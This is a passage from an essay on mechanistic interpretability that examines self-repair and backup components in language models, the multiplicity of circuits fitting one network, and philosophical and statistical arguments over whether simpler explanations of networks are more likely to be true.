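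Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the most likely token, with its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when later layers are recomputed after the replacement.

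The total effect was often much smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

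In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads on general text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head made the right token more likely.

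### What the repair consists of

Some of this repair happens without backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it makes the rest grow by 2%. The logit then falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

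Repair can also come from a component that normally works against the one removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Nothing has replaced the head, even though 70% of its effect appears to have been repaired. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though it was not the same neuron on every prompt.

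Ablation can also put the model into an abnormal state, which can make a component look more or less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting activations to zero because this tends to change the size of the stream more than other ablations do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case where zero ablation makes neurons look relevant to a question when they probably aren't. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer to multiple-choice questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model relied on a constant signal from them rather than information about a particular city.

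The backup name movers still seem to be real. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing each head with and without the three name movers present, then ranked heads by how much larger the effect was without them. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% rose to 98% when they held the normalisation factors fixed, so normalisation doesn't explain the result.

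Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their ordinary outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The method needs only two ablations per candidate, instead of one for every possible set, but someone has to choose which components to remove first. Evidence beyond the name circuit is weaker. The ranking agreed at least somewhat with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

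### Backups that were already active

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup completely idle in the intact network can look exactly like an irrelevant component. But the real backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact network, and their contribution rose gradually to 1.68 as the name movers were removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a fixed response already present in the intact network. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activity in steps from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step λ, they measured how much other directions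 in the network contributed to the verdict. They modelled the contribution of direction r as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact network, 0 at the halfway point and −1 after a complete swap. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons. A negative γ means the contribution grows steadily as the signal weakens. If a backup switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

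Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to contributions at three values of λ explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two values in between, depending on the model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response that was checked. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

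This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the main experiment covers only one task. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the share with negative slopes may not hold for networks in general.

Compensation also occurs in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other on ordinary text in five of seven model families. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and changing the strength of one layer's output changed how much the next layer corrected it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this cancellation can't explain its backup name movers.

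A small circuit that leaves out opposing components can be wrong even about normal behaviour. If one component adds 10 to a logit and another subtracts 3, a circuit with only the first gives 10 where the network gives 7. Leaving out components that push in both directions can hide the error, because their missing effects partly cancel. This may be why the smaller name circuit was so faithful, since it lacked both the backups and the heads that oppose the right name.

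### Counting the circuits that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They tested every possible circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly.

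They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into "on" and "off". The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. A placement passed if swapping activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried had placements that passed, 159 in total. In another XOR network, 59 circuits were perfect and had 114,230 interpretations, and 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed the swapping test.

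Some of these explanations differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit, the output neuron can be read as "not P" or as "Q and not P", where P and Q are the gates assigned to the two neurons before it. The two readings disagree only when P and Q are both off, and no input produces that combination. An intervention that forced both off could distinguish them. The swapping test is stricter than matching the output, but four of the 56 formulas still passed it.

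Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A language model is both much larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many interpretations to expect for it.

Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by sparsity in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that can guarantee several forms of minimality, but in the OR example, A alone and B alone are both minimal, so even a proof of minimality would leave the choice open.

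### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a language model, but they can look for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to find a set of edges in GPT-2 that could do the name task with all other edges set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence.

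The researchers conclude that having several mechanisms for the same task is part of the model's normal operation, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. In the OR example, removing one route would have left the other working. The second circuit may depend on the 96 shared edges, or it may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal damaged performance. As with Drori's circuit for a nonsensical task, finding edges that can perform a task doesn't establish that the model uses them for it.

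Their smallest circuit is stronger evidence that the smallest circuit need not be the mechanism. It had only three edges, and removing any one of them still left other good circuits to find. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe passes through at least three kinds of head in sequence. The first detects the repeated name, the next steers attention away from it, and the last copies the other name. A path from the input through three heads to the output needs at least four edges, so if this description is even roughly right, the three-edge circuit is too small to be the mechanism, even though it does the task.

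Yavuz found rival sets of neurons, but these may not be rival mechanisms either. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as what the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower is. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model was given only the first step (which country the tower is in). Across three small models, this made the models rank the intermediate answer (France) above the right one (Paris) for 28 of 32 questions.

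Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preferred answer, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it. But the neurons' effects mostly added up, as in an ADDER gate. If each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 logit and the lead is 4, any four neurons will remove it, so 495 different subsets of four would work even though all 12 neurons do the same thing. Consistent with this, non-overlapping subsets were more common for questions where the lead was small, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "small" after seeing some of the results.

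Different circuits may also be interchangeable in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits from different kinds of input could look different but work in each other's place in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for recalling items at different positions in a text. Circuits for positions further apart shared fewer edges and worked less well in each other's place. To tell whether two circuits are rival explanations, researchers therefore need to try each one in the other's place as well as count the edges they share.

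### When a backup belongs in the explanation

A reasonable defence of small circuits is that an explanation of normal behaviour should not include components that do nothing on normal inputs. An account of how a hospital gets its electricity on an ordinary day can leave out the emergency generator. Likewise, an explanation of how GPT-2 completes a particular set of sentences can leave out a head that contributes nothing to those completions, whatever that head would do after an ablation.

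Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair rarely hides the most important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If repair conceals 70% of a head's effect but the remaining 30% is still ten times a typical head's effect, researchers will find that head. Rushing and Nanda warn that borderline components are harder to find reliably, and that repair can be complete on some narrow sets of prompts.

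The defence works only if the omitted component is idle, which it often isn't. In the OR example, both components are active, so a circuit with only A describes half of what happens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a similar case in Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. Opposing components are active too, and the backup name movers contribute something even before the main ones are removed.

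Whether a backup component is idle also depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names in more general text, so they are spares only on the sentences that Wang and colleagues used. A small circuit that omits them can be accurate for those sentences but incomplete as an account of how GPT-2 copies names in general.

The defence fails completely for questions about how the network would behave if it were changed. A developer who wants to stop GPT-2 from completing names might delete the three name movers. The smaller circuit contains nothing to replace them, so a developer relying on it would expect the model to fail, but the model loses only 5% of its logit difference. The same problem arises when someone wants to know whether an edit has removed an ability or only one of the mechanisms that produce it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for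 an output lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that would compensate for its loss. The layer that acts can be enough to explain an ordinary output, but predicting the effect of an edit requires including both.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic position that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control. Several circuits could then be acceptable at once. But a circuit that leads to a wrong prediction about an edit's effect also fails by this standard, however accurately it reproduces the unedited model's behavior.

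Researchers who want to predict the effects of edits can remove the main components and search again for backups. Gong and colleagues added the eight heads found this way to a circuit without backups. This reduced the difference between how the circuit and the model responded to losing the three name mover heads from 0.47 to 0.24 logits. That improvement applies to removing those three heads, and a different edit could involve other components.

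## Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true

The last premise in the argument for few parts is that, if two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. This premise gives researchers a reason to choose among circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. Philosophers and statisticians have defended it in several ways, mostly with the natural sciences in mind. Their arguments depend on what "simpler" means and on conditions that may not hold for a trained network.

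### Three measures of simplicity

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, distinguishes three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, such as latents or edges. Conciseness is its description length in bits. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that these measures can rank explanations differently.

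Suppose one researcher explains a behaviour of GPT-2 small with 20 SAE latents and another explains it with 200 neurons. The latent explanation is more parsimonious because it uses fewer components. But a reader who has the model and not the SAE also needs the latents' 20 directions. Each direction has 768 numbers, so at one byte per number the 20 directions take about 123,000 bits. The model has 36,864 MLP neurons, so identifying one takes about 15 bits and identifying 200 takes about 3,000. For this reader, the neuron explanation therefore has a much shorter description length.

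Suppose the 20 directions came from a random number generator, as in an SAE with a random decoder. If a 1,000-bit program can regenerate the whole dictionary, and selecting 20 latents takes another 300 bits, the explanation using latents has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 1,300 bits. A list of 200 neurons with no pattern needs about 1,800 bits, even if their order doesn't matter. The explanation using latents is again simpler, although its directions have nothing to do with the network.

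Description lengths also depend on the language, so a hypothesis can be complicated in one language and simple in another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry explains. Information theory partly solves this problem, because switching languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity by no more than the length of a translation program. That difference hardly matters for an explanation of several megabytes, but in the example above, the translation program could easily be longer than the 500 bits that separate the two explanations.

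### Starting with simple hypotheses

One defence of simplicity is that simple hypotheses deserve a higher probability before any evidence comes in. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving each scientific law a prior probability of

2⁻ᵏ

where k is a complexity score that Jeffreys calculated from the law's differential equation. A law with a score of 5 starts at 1/32, and one with a score of 8 starts at 1/256. If both then fit the data equally well, the first remains eight times as probable.

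Karl Popper objected that Jeffreys's prior, which gives simpler hypotheses higher probability, breaks the rules of probability. Every straight line y = a + bx also belongs to the family y = a + bx + cx², with c = 0, so the larger family must be at least as probable as the smaller one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is to exclude c = 0 from the larger family, so that the two hypotheses compete. This makes Jeffreys's prior consistent but doesn't justify it. Popper also preferred simple hypotheses, but he considered them less probable, because they rule out more, and therefore easier to refute.

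Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines two better reasons for such a prior. The first, which goes back to Jeffreys, is that there is no limit to how complex a theory can be. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probabilities of higher and higher levels of complexity must eventually approach zero, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, though they could still peak at a moderate level. The second reason is that complex theories usually outnumber simple ones, so even if every level of complexity is equally likely, each complex theory gets a smaller share of its level's probability. Huemer notes that someone can therefore prefer each simple theory to each complex one and still believe that the truth is probably complex.

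Neither reason works well for circuits. A network has a finite number of components, so its circuits can't keep getting more complex forever. Counting the possible circuits of each size doesn't always favour smaller ones either. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small is equally likely to have any number of heads from 0 to 144, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. There are about 35 times as many sets of four heads as sets of three, so a particular set of three is about 35 times as probable as a particular set of four. But only one set contains all 144 heads, and it is 487,344 times as probable as any particular set of three.

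The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that preferring simpler explanations has no general justification and is reasonable only if facts about the subject support it. For networks, the most relevant fact would be that they compute sparsely. So on Sober's view, the argument for explanations with few parts has a premise, that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, which depends on its first premise, that networks compute sparsely.

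### The penalty on flexible models

The argument that Huemer finds most promising doesn't need a prior in favour of simplicity. Let S be a simple hypothesis, C a complex one and E the evidence. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

Suppose S allows two possible results and C allows four, and under each hypothesis the allowed results are equally likely. A result that both allow then has probability 1/2 under S and 1/4 under C. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable and the experiment gives such a result, the probability of S, the simple hypothesis, rises to 2/3 and that of C falls to 1/3, because more of the possible results would have ruled out S.

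In Huemer's example, a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment. A power failure would explain this better than a burnt-out bulb and an unrelated computer crash, which could have happened at different times. Similarly, suppose researchers save 100 copies of a network during training, and two abilities first appear in the same copy. If one mechanism produces both abilities and could have formed at any point, the probability of both first appearing in that copy is 1/100, compared with 1/10,000 for two unrelated mechanisms, so the evidence favours a single mechanism by 100 to 1.

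Huemer then changes the example. Someone returns from six months away and finds the lamp and the computer off. Two separate failures are now the better explanation, because a power failure would have to be happening at the moment of return. The simplicity of a single cause no longer seems to matter. The same is true if researchers have only the finished network, with both abilities present. Both hypotheses predict this equally well, so the evidence favours neither, and the one with fewer mechanisms is no more likely for being simpler.

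This argument depends on how many different results a hypothesis could have fit, and an explanation with few parts can fit many. An SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B has about 38 million adjustable numbers in its decoder, however few latents are active on each token. A search for a small circuit can also choose from an enormous number of candidates. We should therefore give a small explanation credit only if it made a prediction that could have failed.

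### Overfitting, prediction and truth

Statisticians usually justify simplicity by pointing to overfitting. Measurements contain noise, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point by fitting the noise as well as the pattern. It will then predict new points badly.

Two widely used rules put a price on each parameter. If L is the likelihood of the best-fitting curve, k its number of parameters and n the number of data points, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) selects the model with the highest value of

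(log L)/n − k/n

and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) the one with the highest value of

(log L)/n − (k log n)/2n

With 1,000 data points, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1 to be worth including under AIC, but by about 3.5 under BIC. A parameter that raises it by 2 would therefore be worth including under AIC but not under BIC.

Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster don't see this as a contradiction, because the rules can serve different aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that AIC might be best for predicting accurately and BIC for finding the model that is probably true. Forster thinks scientists mostly care about accurate prediction.

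Choosing the model that predicts best can conflict with choosing the true one. Suppose a variable has a true effect of 0.1, but estimates of that effect from noisy data are typically off by 0.3. Using the estimate gives an average squared error of 0.09, while leaving the variable out gives 0.01. The simpler model predicts better even though it falsely implies that the variable has no effect. So when a simpler model predicts better, the reason may not be that it is closer to the truth.

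### Explaining a system without noise

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a trained network, because its activations contain no measurement noise. Leaving a component with a small effect out of the explanation adds error without removing any noise. Gauderis and colleagues point out that an interpreter has a complete description of the system. They therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than trading accuracy against simplicity as AIC and BIC do.

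An explanation can still overfit, because researchers test it on only some inputs and interventions. A short explanation offers some protection, since there are fewer short explanations to choose from. Call an explanation wrong if it disagrees with the network on at least 5% of inputs. It passes n random tests with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. There are at most 2ᴸ explanations that are L bits long, so the probability that any wrong one passes is at most

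2ᴸ × 0.95ⁿ

Keeping this below 1% takes about 1,440 tests if the explanations are 100 bits long and about 13,600 if they are 1,000 bits long.

This is a sound reason to trust a short explanation that fits, but researchers can get the same protection for an explanation of any length. If they choose a single explanation and test it on fresh inputs only after their search is finished, 90 tests are enough. Fresh inputs are easy to get for a language model. Neither calculation covers kinds of inputs or interventions that the tests left out, so any explanation, short or long, could still fail on those.

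### Maps that can fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an explanation can overfit without any noise. The paper examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A function called an alignment map rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates, and researchers assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. They then run the same kind of swapping test as Méloux and colleagues, using the map in reverse to turn the changed coordinates back into activations.

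Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The assumptions include that the activations in every layer still distinguish every input, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output. The map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself by decoding the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer and producing activations that lead to that answer.

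In practice, the maps could even fit networks that had not learned the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to test a simple algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task, though less well. But its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen in training, so much of the apparent success came from memorising names.

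Simpler maps were more informative. For the largest model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, while a linear map's fit improved roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but they admit that they can't formally justify the inference. They also see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map.

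Some restriction on the map is therefore necessary, for the reason given in Huemer's argument. If a map can fit anything, its success is no evidence. But a useful restriction may not match how the network works. A linear map can fail because the network doesn't use the algorithm, or because the network stores the variables in a form that no linear map can read, as the small recurrent networks with onion codes did. Similarly, limiting the number of parts makes it possible for an explanation to fail, but it may fail only because the network uses more parts than the limit allows.

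### A virtue, or a convenience?

*Evaluating Explanations* takes a more favourable view of simplicity, listing it among the explanatory virtues, which it defines as properties that reliably indicate truth. It puts simplicity among the three most important, along with success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

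where k is a measure of complexity. An exception that makes the data more probable by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state would lower this score by 7, so it doesn't belong in the explanation. This discourages researchers from rescuing a failed explanation with one exception after another.

However, one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own examples suggests that simplicity isn't always a sign of truth. They describe a "straightforward explanation", a complete record of the network's calculations on an input. It is accurate, precise and testable, and it proves that the network gives a particular output for that input. They reject it because it is long and unilluminating. Yet this explanation is certainly true even though it is the least simple one available, and leaving out some of the calculations would make it easier to read but no more accurate.

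Such a record covers only one input, while researchers want explanations that apply to new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise the record for making no new predictions. This is a reason to value general explanations rather than short ones, because researchers can check how well an explanation generalises without measuring its length.

Gauderis and colleagues give simplicity a more limited role. Faithfulness is a requirement in their framework, and simplicity only selects among the explanations that meet it. They divide the cost of an explanation into representation complexity, the bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity, the bits needed to relate those parts to concepts that people understand. Suppose a researcher replaces a description M with a more compressed one, M′. By their parsimony criterion, the new explanation is at least as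 concise if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

If the new description takes 1,000 fewer bits to represent but its parts take 400 more bits to interpret, the whole explanation is 600 bits shorter. If the parts take 1,500 more bits to interpret, it is 500 bits longer. Neither a sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty nor a limit on the number of edges counts these extra bits of interpretation.

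The hope that compression also helps people understand a network depends on what Gauderis and colleagues call explanatory optimism, a conjecture from earlier work by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The conjecture is that if a system has learned an implicit explanation of its subject, people can understand most of the system's important behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues suggest building this hope into the code that measures representation complexity, so that descriptions people find easier also count as shorter. They prove that any compression then satisfies the criterion, but state that "none of our formal results assume explanatory optimism to be true".

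That makes the theorem safe but limits what we can conclude from it. It guarantees a benefit only if the code ranks descriptions as people would, and it doesn't provide such a code. It also concerns whether an explanation is concise, not whether it is true. Two descriptions that reproduce every part of a network exactly are both true, even if one is ten times as long.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much accuracy an explanation loses as it becomes simpler. They used explanations to prove lower limits on a model's accuracy, assuming that whatever an explanation left out behaved in the worst possible way. A false or incomplete explanation therefore gives a lower limit that is still valid but weak.

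The models were transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them. They found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They turned this account into 102 kinds of proof and measured the length of each by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. They also estimated how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. Three examples show the range:

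| Proof | Operations | Unexplained parameters | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check the head's functions separately | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the head | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

Understanding the model initially made the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The shortest proofs were less faithful to the model because they treated small parts of it as structurally simpler than they are.

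Among proofs of similar length, though, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Many of the short proofs replace the matrix that controls attention with a rank-one approximation. The closer a model's actual matrix was to rank one, the higher the accuracy these proofs tended to guarantee. We can therefore use compact proofs to distinguish good short explanations from bad ones, which we can't do by counting parts.

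The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one technique for combining two sources of error, the 70% guarantee in the table fell to 35%, although the proof left about as many parameters unexplained. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each of several matrices separately. They then had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way, which made the guarantee worthless even though the actual combined error was small. A weak guarantee may therefore mean only that nobody knows how to prove that the errors cancel.

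Later work applied the method to modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees there too, so adding detail made the explanations more accurate. People wrote those proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but note that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

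### The bet on sparsity

Some statisticians defend sparse methods without claiming that the world is sparse. Robert Tibshirani, who invented the lasso, recommends the "bet on sparsity", a principle from a 2001 book he wrote with Trevor Hastie and a colleague. An L1 penalty can find the truth efficiently if it is sparse in some basis, while no method can recover a dense truth without a large amount of data for each parameter. A researcher with limited data therefore has little to lose by assuming sparsity. This is a good reason to try a sparse method, but it isn't evidence that the truth is sparse.

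The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a 2013 blog post that in social science, the truth is dense. For example, people tend to know others of their own age and sex, and Gelman expects every such pattern to vary at least slightly with every other. On this view, effects range continuously from large to small and none is exactly zero, so there is no short list of true causes to recover, and failing to recover one is no loss. Gelman still finds sparse models useful because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable, but does not count protection against overfitting as a special advantage, since a penalty that shrinks all the coefficients without removing any can also provide it.

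One commenter objected that any usable model treats most of the world as irrelevant, so useful models imply some sparsity. Gelman agreed that a model with few predictors is sparse in that sense, but still denied that the reality behind it is sparse. Another commenter had compared the two kinds of penalty on text data and found that the sparse one sometimes predicted better but often predicted worse.

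Assuming that simpler explanations are more likely to be true makes more sense for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than for circuits. Each activation vector has its own latent values, so more text never provides much data about any one of them. For a circuit, researchers can measure the effect of any component on as many prompts as they like. They may not have enough computing power to test every combination of components, which is a reason to start with small circuits but doesn't make those circuits more likely to be correct.

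Gelman's position also works well for networks. A researcher can present a sparse description of a dense computation as a useful approximation, as long as it comes with a measure of what it omits, such as the error nodes in attribution graphs. Problems arise when someone treats the zeros in the description as facts about the network.

### Why simple explanations are convincing

People are inclined to make that mistake. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments on whether people judge explanations with fewer causes to be better and more likely to be true. In one task, participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one of them. Participants also learned how common the diseases were.

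Participants tended to choose the single-disease explanation even when the two-disease explanation was more probable, and they switched only when the two-disease explanation was about four times as likely. This preference is partly rational, since one cause is more probable than two independent ones if all three are equally common. But participants gave simplicity weight even when they had the frequencies. Those who chose the simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate afterwards how common its disease was.

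People judge simplicity differently from how circuit researchers usually measure it. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, a 2017 paper by Pacer and Lombrozo, participants preferred explanations with fewer *unexplained* causes, not fewer causes in total. If one unexplained cause leads to four others, the explanation has one unexplained cause but five causes in total. A circuit with many components that all follow from one early signal might therefore seem simple to a reader, even though a search that penalises every edge would favour a smaller circuit.

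Omissions are easy to miss as well. Neuroscience News reports on later research by Vrantsidis, who recommends explicitly considering causes that an explanation doesn't mention. Interpretability researchers have particular reason to do this, because a circuit diagram shows only the components someone chose to keep. *Evaluating Explanations* warns that an explanation of a network can seem plausible but be a complete confabulation. If people find short explanations more convincing than the evidence warrants, their judgement is a poor check on a method that already favours short explanations.

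People don't always prefer the explanation with fewer causes. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo describe giving 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation with one of three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. It was weaker when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect. When either of the two causes would have been enough alone, as in the two-route network, participants preferred the explanation with both.
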